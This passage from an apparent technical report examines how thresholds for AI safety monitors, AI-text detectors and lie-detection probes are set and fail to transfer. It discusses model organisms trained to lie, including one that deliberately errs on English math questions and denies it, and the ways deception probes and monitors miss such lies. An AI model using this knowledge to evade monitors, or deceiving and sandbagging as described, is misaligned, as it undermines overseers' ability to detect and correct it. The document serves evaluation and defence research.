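The most demanding procedure is to freeze the threshold and then test on data from new sources. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) applies it to detectors of AI-written text. One detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, had a balanced accuracy of 99.5% on question answers like those it was trained on. With the same threshold, it averaged 77.9% across five new sources. A drop like this may come from a misplaced threshold, worse ranking of the texts, or both, and the frozen-threshold result alone doesn't show which. An oracle threshold can help diagnose the cause. If it restores most of the lost performance, recalibration will help. Otherwise, the detector needs retraining.

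### TPR at a fixed false-positive rate

Reading TPR at 1% FPR off the test set's ROC curve sets a threshold using the benign test labels, as in the sabotage comparison by Hollinsworth and colleagues. This is easy to miss when a paper reports the figure without mentioning a threshold.

Choosing the threshold on the test set to meet an FPR limit tends to understate the true FPR. Suppose the test set has 100 benign texts and the evaluator reports the highest TPR at an FPR of at most 1%. The lowest threshold that meets this limit is the second-highest benign score. On average, a new benign text from the same source exceeds that score with probability 2/101, so the true FPR averages about 2%, twice the stated rate. With 1,000 benign texts, the lowest threshold is the eleventh-highest score and the true FPR averages 11/1,001, or 1.1%.

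A misplaced threshold can do more damage. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), another paper on AI-written text, reports results on RAID, a public benchmark that covers eight kinds of writing, from recipes to poetry. RAID sets a separate threshold for each kind, so that exactly 5% of the human-written texts of that kind are flagged as AI-written. A teacher or moderator would need labelled human texts of every kind to do the same. The choice of threshold probably matters little for the paper's main detector at a 5% FPR, where it catches at least 98% of AI texts of every kind. But a version built on RoBERTa caught 99.13% of AI-written book summaries at a 5% FPR and only 35.45% at 1%. With scores that close together, a slightly misplaced threshold could reduce recall by more than half.

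For its other benchmarks, the same paper uses a stricter method, choosing one threshold on validation data and keeping it fixed. Its headline results therefore come from two procedures at opposite ends of the ranking and aren't directly comparable.

### Layers, prompts and seeds

Besides the threshold, an evaluator can use test labels to choose which layer of the model a probe reads, how a monitor's prompt is worded, or which random seed training starts from. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, chose the weights of their classifier pairs on test data. If an evaluator tries 20 versions and reports the best, the last column of the table of useless detectors applies. However, neighbouring layers or similar prompts make similar mistakes, so 20 such versions count as fewer than 20 independent tries.

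Even without a threshold, choosing a prompt by its score on the test set inflates the reported performance. Suppose we try 20 yes-or-no prompts, and with each one the model flags half of the texts at random. With 50 texts per class, the best prompt would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.59, even though all 20 are useless.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared existing ways of detecting hallucinations from disagreement among a model's repeated answers. They trained a neural network on the same disagreements to estimate the best performance possible, and found that the top existing method came very close to it in each of six settings. But the top method differed between settings, so a user, who has to choose one before seeing the labels, may do worse than the comparison suggests. Xue and colleagues do say that there should be enough validation data to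 choose the method and its settings.

Chauhan's results can be used to estimate how much such a choice inflates AUROC. For each combination of model and dataset, Chauhan used the scorer with the highest AUROC out of six that measure consistency, five that measure the probability of the words and four that ask a language model to judge the answer. The cross-fitted check kept these choices fixed. In a separate experiment, Chauhan chose the best of the four judges on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Averaged over the twelve combinations, the judge's AUROC was 0.650 on the held-out half, against 0.652 for the best judge chosen and tested on all the data. The held-out figure was higher in six combinations and lower in six. Picking the best of four judges on the test data therefore seems to have added almost nothing on average, though halves of 250 answers are too noisy to rule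 out an effect of 0.01 or 0.02.

The rule can also pick a scorer that doesn't work. When GPT-4o answered questions with no known answer, the best of the six consistency scorers had an AUROC of 0.499, about the same as chance. One of the categories contained 28% of the answers, which Chauhan attributes to that scorer's constant output.

Chauhan handled the choice of layer better. Chauhan trained probes on four layers of Llama-3-8B to test whether the model's activations show when it is making up an answer to such a question. The AUROCs were 0.63, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.43. Chauhan reported all four, whereas reporting only the 0.63 would have suggested a modest success. Chauhan also set 0.60 in advance as the AUROC that would count as a signal, and used 98.75% confidence intervals instead of 95% ones to account for the four attempts (a Bonferroni correction). Only one layer was then distinguishable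 from chance, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.73. Chauhan calls this weak evidence, which is about right for a test with 36 correct answers.

The random seed can matter even more than the layer at strict operating points. When Mady and colleagues trained one version of their detector with three seeds, its TPR at 1% FPR on RAID's test set varied by 10.68 points. With that spread, reporting only the best run would overstate the average of the three by at least 3.56 points. Balanced accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points over five seeds in a related experiment.

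Keeping the test labels secret doesn't prevent this kind of selection. RAID's organisers hold back the labels of its official test set and return only scores. Mady and colleagues submitted eight versions of their detector and chose the one with the highest TPR at 1% FPR, 96.57%. The runner-up scored 94.72%. The gap between them is much smaller than the spread between seeds, and each version was trained only once. Mady and colleagues say that differences of a few points between versions are only indicative. Their main finding, that cleaning up disguised characters before scoring a text defeats two kinds of attack, doesn't depend on which version they chose. The cleaning raised the share of texts with look-alike letters that one version caught from 11% to 95%.

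It is usually right to make these choices on validation data, which keeps lucky choices from inflating the reported test result, but this can still select the worse detector when the validation results are noisy. On the validation data of Mady and colleagues, the RoBERTa version had a TPR of 85.29% at 1% FPR, and a version built on BERT, an older language model, had 76.09%. On the hidden test set, BERT scored 90.54% and RoBERTa 71.23%, so choosing on validation data would have picked the detector that did 19 points worse. The confidence interval for RoBERTa's validation result was a warning sign, at 15.7 points wide compared with 2.1 for the main detector.

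### How large the gap is in practice

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) attempts to measure the effect of using test labels to choose a threshold. Its monitor reviews every action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file, and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. A threshold separates "execute" from "ask". The over-ask rate is the share of harmless actions on which the monitor interrupts the user, and the under-ask rate is the share of actions needing confirmation that it lets through.

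The main results use a threshold of 0.68, which gave the lowest sum of the two rates on the 1,436 test cases. As a check, Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.65 on development data, fixed it, and ran the test again.

| | Threshold 0.68, chosen on test data | Threshold 0.65, chosen on development data |
|---|---|---|
| Over-ask rate | 5.05% | 4.63% |
| Under-ask rate | 4.96% | 5.12% |
| Sum of the two rates | 10.01% | 9.75% |
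| Refusal recall | 92.68% | 92.65% |
| Accuracy | 91.02% | 91.09% |

The frozen threshold has the lower sum, which can't happen with one model on one test set, because 0.68 was supposed to give the lowest sum of any threshold. Refusal recall also differs, although the monitor classifies refusals before it applies the threshold. The second column probably comes from a newly trained model, since Chen and colleagues describe the check as a rerun and took the development data out of the original training data. The table therefore compares two models as well as two thresholds, and it doesn't give the oracle gap. Running the sweep on the second model as well would have given that gap.

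Even so, the gap is probably small. The test set has about 550 harmless actions and 490 that need confirmation, so the two columns differ by only two or three actions in one class and one in the other. Choosing the best threshold on that many cases would raise a useless detector's balanced accuracy by only about two points, and a good detector's by less.

The thresholds that Chen and colleagues report for separate services are more doubtful. They repeated the sweep for a password manager, a database and a ticketing system, and found best thresholds of 0.78, 0.50 and 0.38. They conclude that the best threshold is more cautious for riskier services. The conclusion is plausible, but they used the weakest procedure in the ranking, and the test set averages only 86 cases for each of its eight services. Three thresholds fitted to samples of that size could fall in the expected order by chance.

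Mady and colleagues froze the threshold of each of six versions of their detector, then searched for the best threshold on each of four benchmarks. This gave them 24 oracle gaps, which are the differences in balanced accuracy between the best threshold and the frozen one.

| Benchmark | Average gap over six versions | Gap for the released detector |
|---|---|---|
| HC3-QA (answers to questions) | 0.11 points | 0.01 points |
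| M4 (several kinds of writing) | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| MAGE (several kinds of writing, 27 AI models) | 0.35 points | 0.10 points |
| HC3-SI (summaries, translations and paraphrases) | 4.15 points | 2.97 points |

No version lost as much as one point on the first three benchmarks, but one lost 13.58 points on HC3-SI. An oracle threshold would have raised the released detector's balanced accuracy on HC3-SI from 83.50% to about 86.5%, and the paper's headline average over HC3-QA, HC3-SI and MAGE from 93.14% to about 94.2%. The frozen threshold avoided this inflation, nearly all of which would have come from HC3-SI, the one difficult benchmark.

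Almost none of the 2.97 points can be due to chance. HC3-SI has about 19,000 texts per class, and searching for the best threshold on that many texts would raise a useless detector's score by only 0.3 points. The rest comes from a misplaced threshold, because AI texts that closely follow a human-written original get different scores from the texts used to set it.

The shape of the threshold curve, which plots balanced accuracy against the threshold, might predict this gap without labels from the new data. A misplaced threshold lowers accuracy less if the curve has a broad plateau than if it has a sharp peak. Mady and colleagues say that their earlier work, *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, explained the gap this way for a different family of models. They tested the explanation on the 24 gaps by measuring the width of the range of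 thresholds that gave balanced accuracy within one point of the best. Wider ranges were weakly correlated with smaller gaps overall (−0.35), but the correlations within the four benchmarks were −0.19, +0.48, +0.52 and −0.90. Mady and colleagues concluded that the benchmark, not the curve's shape, determines the gap.

That conclusion seems too strong. Each of the four correlations is computed from only six versions of the detector, and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be unlikely by chance. Only the −0.90 does, and it has the expected sign. The paper also notes that the curves for HC3-SI have sharp peaks while those for HC3-QA and M4 have broad plateaus, and it attributes the large gap to the peaks. Width can't be the whole explanation, because the drop in performance also depends on how far the frozen threshold is from the peak, and a sharp peak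 does no harm if the threshold lands on it.

An evaluator can therefore expect a small gap when the test set is large, the threshold came from similar data, and the curve is flat around that threshold. The formula gives a cautious estimate of the part of the gap due to luck. With about 2,000 texts per class, a single search raises even a useless detector's score by only one point, and with 200 it raises it by three. To gauge the part due to misplacement, the evaluator can move the threshold up and down on the calibration data and see how quickly performance falls. The curve should also be high, because a useless detector has a flat curve at 0.5 and gains the most from a search.

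## Checking that the threshold still holds on new data

An evaluator can choose a threshold without seeing any test labels and still get far more false alarms than planned. The threshold is fixed, but the classifier's scores vary with the content, language and length of what users write.

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, harmful scores have the same spread around a mean of 3, and an operator sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives a false positive rate of 1%. Then the traffic changes, perhaps because a new system prompt precedes every message, and every score shifts by the same amount.

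| Change in all scores | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Down by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |

A uniform shift in scores doesn't change AUROC, because the texts keep their order. Reviewers would notice an upward shift, since even half a standard deviation more than triples the false alarms. A downward shift is easier to miss because false alarms nearly disappear, which looks like an improvement, while recall falls by half. Anthropic's classifiers raised fewer alarms on production traffic than on WildChat, so a fall in alarms is realistic.

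Stricter thresholds are more sensitive to a shift in scores. If all scores rise by 1, false alarms increase 18-fold at a target FPR of 0.1% and 9-fold at a target of 1%.

### Longer and shorter texts

A change in text length can alter the FPR even if individual tokens score the same as before. Whether the FPR rises or falls depends on how the monitor combines its token scores.

When a monitor averages token scores, its false positive rate at a fixed threshold can change with reply length. Suppose benign token scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average over a 100-token reply then has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.233 gives a false positive rate of 1%. Averages over 25 tokens have twice that standard deviation, so the same threshold flags 12% of benign 25-token replies. It flags almost no benign 400-token replies. Real token scores are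 correlated within a reply, so the effect of length is usually smaller.

A monitor that uses the highest score from several parts of an input can raise more false alarms on longer inputs. The detector that Goehausen and Sousa tested splits long prompts into chunks and uses the highest chunk score, so each extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm. Every prompt in their benchmark fitted into one chunk, but they also use the detector on production traffic with longer prompts. If the false alarm rate were 1% per chunk, the rate for a ten-chunk document would be 9.6% if the chunks were independent and 1% if they always scored alike. Testing only single-chunk prompts can't narrow that range.

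Goehausen and Sousa check for length bias by calculating the correlation between text length and score, and they treat anything above 0.3 in either direction as a warning. They calculate it for each source of texts as well as overall, because opposite biases in two sources can cancel out. This would catch a detector that gives longer texts higher scores, but it could miss the averaging problem, where short texts have the same mean score as long ones but vary more. Measuring the FPR separately for short, medium and long benign texts catches both problems.

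### One percent of tokens or one percent of replies

The operator can also calibrate the threshold on one unit and raise alarms on another. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported this mismatch in a well-known deception probe.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the probe in 2025. It scores every token of a reply, and the reply's score is the average. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at an FPR of 1%, with the threshold set on replies to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. To get a 1% FPR on replies, one should average the token scores within each Alpaca reply and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages.

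The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and took the 99th percentile of the pool. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published performance only by copying this step. When they calculated the percentile over replies, recall on the Roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The two percentiles can differ a great deal. Suppose there are 100 benign replies. In 95 of them, each of the 200 tokens scores 0. The other five have only four tokens each, all scoring 2. Only 20 of the 19,020 tokens in the pool (about 0.1%) score above 0, so the pool's 99th percentile is 0. But five of the 100 replies have an average above 0, so the FPR is 5%, not 1%. Taking the percentile over replies would put the threshold at 2. A deceptive reply with an average of 1 would be flagged at the pooled threshold but missed at the corrected one.

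Something like this may have happened with the real probe. Recall fell after the correction, so the corrected threshold must be higher, and the original one probably flagged more than 1% of Alpaca replies. The published recall was therefore measured at a higher false positive rate than the stated one. Short replies with high scores would explain this, but Cooney and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

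Pooling can also make a threshold too strict. In the earlier example of 100-token replies with independent token scores, the pooled 99th percentile is 2.33, ten times the correct threshold of 0.233. The classifier would flag almost no replies, and recall would fall sharply.

A simple check finds both errors. After setting the threshold, the evaluator runs the complete monitor on the calibration texts and counts the alarms in the unit reviewers will see. If 5% of the calibration replies raise an alarm when the target is 1%, the code has a mistake, because the threshold was set to meet the target on this same data.

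Cooney and colleagues say they wouldn't have expected the pooling to matter much. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the threshold was unstable, and that small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, caused large changes in recall. A single recall figure for such a probe isn't very informative, even when the code is correct.

### From prompted lies to trained lies

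After the correction, the threshold is right for Alpaca. Cooney and colleagues then tested it and similar thresholds on two kinds of lies.

For prompted lies, the team used trivia questions that the model could answer, with system prompts that led it to answer honestly or to lie. For trained lies, they built 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. One deliberately makes mistakes in mathematics when the question is in English, and denies doing so. The team retrained every detector for each model and set its threshold to flag 1% of Alpaca replies.

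The table gives their median results for three detectors: the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a "Did-You-Lie" probe that reads the model's activations while the model answers a question about whether it lied, and a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

| | 2025 probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
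| Balanced accuracy, trained lies | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, prompted lies | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, trained lies | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Best balanced accuracy at the trained-lie AUROC (estimate) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy at 1% FPR and the same AUROC (estimate) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The two estimates assume that the scores of honest and lying replies are each normally distributed, with the same standard deviation. If the means are d standard deviations apart, AUROC is Φ(d/√2) and the best balanced accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

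The estimates suggest that recalibration would help little. The 2025 probe and the unrelated-questions classifier already score about as well on trained lies as they would with a perfectly placed 1% threshold. A looser threshold might raise the 2025 probe's balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.68, but its FPR would be about 32%. The main problem is that the detectors' scores separate trained lies from honest answers poorly. The Did-You-Lie probe is also close to its estimated best, perhaps because it flags more than 1% of honest answers here. These estimates are rough, since the median AUROC and the median balanced accuracy may come from different models and real scores may not be normally distributed.

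The cause of the bad ranking also differs between detectors. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model a system prompt containing the instructions behind one of the trained lies, hiding knowledge of the user's gender. The 2025 probe and the unrelated-questions classifier had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51 even on this prompted version, so they fail on this type of lie whether the model was prompted or trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its drop on the trained version probably comes from the training.

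Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes the opposite, and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such belief in seven families of older model organisms. For their own model organisms, they kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed that belief. This is better evidence of lying, but it favours detectors that read the reasoning. A prompted language model that read it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. Prompted lies may also be mislabelled, because a model told to play a role may sincerely adopt the role's beliefs.

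Cooney and colleagues checked the labels in an existing dataset, Harm Pressure Choice, in which models give wrong answers to hazardous questions. They used a model without safety training as the checker, and it disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the checker were right and the 34% were truthful, a perfect detector would seem to miss a third of the lies. An evaluator who saw this might lower the threshold when they should correct the labels.

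Later probes do much better on hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on two model organisms that give the same denial, which is a lie from one and honest from the other. Their strongest probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Using what they call in-distribution thresholds, it had a recall of 94% and an FPR of 3%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.955, close to the best that such an AUROC allows.

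Part of their method should also help thresholds transfer to new data. They ask the model whether it was truthful, fill in the answer "Yes" and then the answer "No", and use the difference between the two probe scores. If a long conversation or an unusual topic adds 0.3 to both scores, the subtraction removes that shift, but it can't remove a shift that affects only one of the answers.

### Good ranking and poor decisions in Aletheia's Quest

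Aletheia's Quest was a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. Detectors had to give each transcript both a score and a yes-or-no decision, so how well they ranked transcripts can be measured separately from how well their thresholds were placed. EleutherAI, a research group that competed, published AUROC and balanced accuracy for its own entries and the organisers' baselines on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus.

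If a detector has a high AUROC, some threshold must give it a fairly high balanced accuracy. Since Youden's J is the largest value of TPR − FPR, the ROC curve can never go above the line TPR = FPR + J. This line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − J, so the area above the curve is at least (1 − J)²/2. Since the best balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, it follows that

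best balanced accuracy ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUROC)/2)

This holds for score distributions of any shape. The next table compares this minimum and the normal estimate with the reported results for Qwen models on Iris.

| Detector | AUROC | Reported balanced accuracy | Guaranteed at the best threshold | Normal estimate at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.950 | 0.635 | 0.842 | 0.88 |
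| Follow-up probe | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.926 | 0.95 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.730 | 0.77 |
| Prompted judge | 0.964 | 0.828 | 0.866 | 0.90 |
| EleutherAI's white-box entry | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.937 | 0.96 |

The mean probe lost at least 0.207 of balanced accuracy to its threshold. Luck can't explain a loss that large, because each dataset had 400 transcripts, and searching for the best threshold on 200 texts per class raises even a useless detector's balanced accuracy by only about 0.03. A deliberately strict threshold wouldn't explain it either. If the scores were normally distributed, a false positive rate of exactly 1% would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.745 for the mean probe and 0.905 for the follow-up probe. The Did-You-Lie probe probably classified every transcript the same way, which would produce a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500. EleutherAI doesn't say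 how the organisers set these thresholds.

Threshold placement also affected strong entries. EleutherAI's black-box entry, which uses no model internals, led its leaderboard for most of the month. On the Notus transcripts from Nemotron models, it had an AUROC of 0.923 and a balanced accuracy of 0.762. A different threshold would have raised the balanced accuracy by at least 0.04.

Readers can do the same calculation for any paper that reports AUROC and balanced accuracy on the same data. If the guaranteed balanced accuracy is well above the reported one, the threshold is in the wrong place for that metric, although it may be right for a low FPR. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), another study of lie detection, reports AUROC, plus recall at a threshold of 0.5, and leaves strict limits on the FPR to future work. Without the FPR, readers can't tell whether a high recall comes from good detection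 or from a threshold that flags almost everything.

The contest ranked entries by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC. EleutherAI gives no reason for the switch. The organisers probably wanted the leaderboard to match the final tests, which they had already planned to rank by average AUROC, according to their pre-contest page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). The switch also changed the order of some detectors. Averaged over both datasets and three model families, the follow-up probe beats the mean probe on balanced accuracy, 0.555 to 0.538, but loses on AUROC, 0.632 to 0.644. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so after the switch teams had no reason to place theirs well.

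The detectors also separated lies from honest statements less well on new data. The best white-box entry had an AUROC of about 0.97 on the validation data. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) recalculated the final ranking of 30 entries on eight of the ten private test datasets, leaving out the two that they couldn't run their own detector on. The top entry had an average AUROC of 0.868. On transcripts of Blood on the Clocktower, a game of bluffing, even the best white-box entry reached only 0.610. The final ranking uses AUROC, so it doesn't show how many lies the detectors would have caught at thresholds fixed in advance.

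Al Zami and colleagues also give an extreme example of a misplaced threshold. They tested a probe on replies in which a model either admits or denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The probe had an AUROC of 0.936, so some threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.82. At the threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca replies, the probe caught none of the 139 lies, so its balanced accuracy was at most 0.5.

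Setting the threshold on this dataset's own honest answers instead would probably still leave the probe catching few lies at an FPR of 1%. Denials of knowledge make up 125 of the 139 lies and 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial would catch 90% of the lies at an FPR of 6.8%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.92. But an FPR of 1% allows only 20 false alarms, and a monitor that detects denials but can't distinguish false ones from true ones would reach that limit after catching about 13% of the lies.

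Al Zami and colleagues also found that setting thresholds on each dataset instead of on Alpaca changed balanced accuracy by a few hundredths at most. When they set the thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. So a large gap between AUROC and balanced accuracy doesn't prove that recalibration will help, because the best threshold may have an FPR that the operator can't accept.

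### False alarms and thresholds by source

The most useful transfer check is to apply the same threshold to every source of benign texts and report the FPR for each. An overall FPR can hide large differences between sources, because a source with few false positives can offset one with many.

Goehausen and Sousa's results show this on a small scale. Their overall FPR was 1.0%, but it was 1.4% on benign prompts from WildGuard and 2.7% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that tests for excessive blocking. These two sources account for about 23 of the roughly 33 false alarms, so the FPR on all the other benign prompts together must be around 0.5%. A company whose users write prompts like those in NotInject should plan for the 2.7%, though that figure is uncertain because it is based on only nine false alarms in 339 prompts.

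Goehausen and Sousa also measure how much the right threshold varies. For each source s, they find the threshold θₛ that gives the target FPR on that source alone. If θ is the global threshold, the spread is

spread = standard deviation of (θₛ − θ) over all sources

The spread would be zero even if the global threshold θ were 0.2 too low for every source, because subtracting the same θ from every value doesn't change the standard deviation. A small spread therefore doesn't show that the global threshold suits every source, and an evaluator should also report the average difference. The check also needs enough benign texts in each source, but some of the benchmarks contain only attacks.

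A difference between thresholds is hard to interpret without knowing how it changes the errors. In five rounds of cross-validation, Goehausen and Sousa's procedure chose thresholds of 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65. They call this tight clustering, which seems like an overstatement, although F1 stayed between 98.48% and 98.68%. Thresholds with similar F1 can still produce very different numbers of false alarms. Changing from their 1% FPR threshold to 0.5 raised F1 from 97.4% to 98.7%, but it also raised the FPR from 1.0% to 4.2%.

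The global threshold is clearly a poor fit for some sources. On BIPIA, a set of attacks hidden in documents and other outside content, F1 was 80.2% at the global threshold and 91.9%, with no false alarms, at a threshold chosen for that source. Some of the improvement is luck, because the source-specific threshold was fitted to the same 125 BIPIA samples it was tested on. An operator could use a separate threshold for such documents, but only if the system can identify them before scoring them.

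### Recalibrating without labels

When harm is rare, an operator can recalibrate on ordinary traffic without labelling it. To flag 0.1% of traffic, they set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of a recent sample of scores. A few harmful exchanges in the sample barely affect the FPR. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches half of these, the caught exchanges account for 0.005 percentage points of the 0.1%, and the FPR is about 0.095%.

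This stops working when harmful exchanges are common. If 1% of exchanges are harmful, the operator flags 1% of traffic, and the monitor catches half of the harmful exchanges, then half of all alarms are correct. The FPR is then about 0.5%, so the threshold is stricter than the operator intended. If recalibration is automatic, attackers could also raise the threshold by sending many high-scoring prompts. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how many texts each account contributes and having someone review large changes to the threshold.

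The operator should set the new threshold on data from one period and measure the flag rate on the next, because the rate on the sample that set the threshold will match the target by construction. This check covers only false alarms. In the first table of this section, all scores had moved together, so recalibration would bring the FPR back to 1% and recall back to 75%. If only the harmful scores had fallen, the flag rate would barely change, and the operator would need new labelled attacks to notice the drop in recall.

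An operator can decide when to recalibrate by monitoring the classifier's scores for changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. For every possible score, the method calculates the share of texts below it in each sample, and it raises an alarm when the largest difference between the two shares exceeds a limit. In 86.8% of test runs, the method raised an alarm after the traffic changed and raised none on a matching stream with no change. When it used the latest 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 texts after the change.

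These tests were fairly easy because the new texts were mostly harmful and the reference texts were benign. Leong notes that they measure a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The drift alarm also has its own threshold, which can likewise fail to hold on new data. On mixed production traffic, it gave 5.4 times as many false alarms unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

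A method that compares whole distributions can also miss changes among the highest scores, the ones that matter for a strict threshold. Suppose a new kind of benign text makes up 3% of traffic and always raises an alarm. The FPR rises from 1% to about 4%, but the largest difference between the old and new cumulative distributions changes by only about 0.03. Chance alone produces an average difference of about 0.12 between two samples of 100 scores. Counting alarms is simpler and works better here, since the count among 10,000 texts would rise from about 100 to about 400.

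Recalibration can't fix a classifier that ranks new data poorly. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog trained lie detectors on half of their lie types and tested them on the rest. AUROC was 0.95 on familiar types and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. If the scores are normally distributed, the best threshold for the new types would give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.64 to 0.68. EleutherAI found that each of five linear probes ranked lies below honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset. When lies rank below honest answers, lowering the threshold adds false alarms faster than it catches lies.

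### Why temperature scaling usually changes no decisions

Temperature scaling is a common way to improve probability calibration, and it is easy to mistake for a fix to the threshold. It divides the logit of each score by a constant T, the temperature. If p is the original score, its logit is z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the new score is

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

Dividing the logits by a T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and dividing by T doesn't change a logit's sign, so no score crosses 0.5. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions as before.

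At any other threshold, the result depends on whether the operator converts the threshold along with the scores. With T = 2, a text's score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The text still raises an alarm if the operator converts both, but it passes if the threshold stays at 0.90, because only texts that originally scored above 0.988 now exceed it. An evaluator who then reports fewer false alarms "after calibration" has only used a stricter threshold, and could have got the same result by raising the original threshold to 0.988 without temperature scaling.

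*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows that temperature scaling can improve a classifier's calibration without correcting its errors. Six general-purpose language models judged balanced sets of harmful and benign texts from seven benchmarks. Hu fitted one temperature for each model on half of the texts and measured calibration error on the other half. Calibration error fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0, but no decision changed. Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of benign texts, and OLMo-2-7B still missed 54% of harmful ones. Reducing Llama's false alarms would require moving its threshold or adding a constant to its logits.

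Temperature scaling affects decisions if the operator sets the threshold by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed detections, because that threshold stays fixed when the scores change. If a monitor is overconfident, correcting its scores moves some of them across the threshold, which should improve the decisions.

### Minimum and actual detection cost

Speaker recognition researchers, who build systems to decide whether two recordings have the same speaker, have a standard way to report the loss from a bad threshold. In evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency, they report two versions of the detection cost, which is the expected cost per decision described in the section on operating points. The actual cost uses a threshold fixed without the test labels, while the minimum cost uses the threshold that does best on the test data. The minimum cost reflects how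 well the system separates the two classes, and the difference between the two costs is the loss from the threshold.

This difference is the oracle gap expressed as a detection cost. If both mistakes are equally bad and half of the texts are harmful, the detection cost is 1 minus balanced accuracy. The mean probe on Iris then has an actual cost of 0.365 and a minimum of at most 0.158. The minimum is an oracle result and so slightly optimistic on small test sets, but readers can see that from the name and compare it with the actual cost beside it.

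Evaluators often divide both costs by the cost of the better of two trivial policies, flagging nothing and flagging everything. A value above 1 means the monitor does worse than that policy. Suppose the company with 100 harmful exchanges in a million considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms. Flagging nothing, the better trivial policy here, has a cost of 100 × 100 = 10,000. At the strict threshold, 50 misses and about 1,000 false alarms give a cost of about 6,000, or about 0.6 after dividing.

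Now suppose all scores rise, so that the same threshold gives a TPR of 78% and an FPR of 1%. The 22 misses and 9,999 false alarms cost about 12,200, and the actual cost becomes 1.2. At this threshold, the company would do better to switch the monitor off, even though recall has improved. But a higher threshold would restore the old operating point, so the minimum cost is still at most 0.6, and the company should recalibrate.

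## Choosing which performance figures to report

To calculate a detection cost, an evaluator has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Accuracy, F1 and AUROC don't require that decision, but each has its own built-in weighting of the two errors, so they can rank the same two monitors differently.

Suppose monitor A scores every harmful text above 99% of benign texts but below the other 1%. It catches no harmful texts at an FPR below 1% and all of them at an FPR above 1%. Monitor B scores 60% of harmful texts above every benign text, and scores the other 40% as if they were benign.

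| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| Best F1, half of texts harmful | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Area under precision–recall curve, half of texts harmful | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0 | 0.60 |
| Best F1, 100 harmful texts per million | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Area under precision–recall curve, 100 harmful texts per million | 0.005 | 0.60 |

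Classifier A's ROC curve runs along the bottom of the plot to an FPR of 0.01 and then goes straight up, so the area under it is 0.99. Classifier B's curve starts at a TPR of 0.6 and rises in a straight line to 1, so the area under it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If a company handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and can review 200 alarms a day, it will catch none of the harmful exchanges with A, because about 10,000 benign exchanges score higher. With B it will catch about 60.

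### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

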